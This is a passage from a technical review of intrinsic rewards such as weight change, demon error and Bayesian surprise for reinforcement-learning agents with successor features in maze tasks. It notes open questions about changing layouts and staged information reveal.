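The importance of the predictors carries over most clearly, since in the T-maze too they determined whether weight change led to the drifter or to the distractor. With states, weight change can also fail in a new way. A maze may offer one route that reveals everything at once and another that reveals less, in stages, and the example with four hidden coins suggests that a reward for absolute change could favour the second. Nobody appears to have tested whether learned behaviour exploits this.

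Most of the 2020 comparison has not been repeated in problems with states. McLeod and colleagues used only weight change as a reward, so it is unknown whether unexpected demon error or Bayesian surprise would lead a system to the right goals in a maze, or how well any of the rewards would work there when a target jumps or targets swap roles.

Their method also assumes that the environment's layout stays fixed. If a door in the maze closed, the successor features would be wrong, and changing the signal weights generally could not correct the predictions. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies environments whose transition probabilities change gradually, but it does not settle which intrinsic reward would lead a system to check whether the door is still open.
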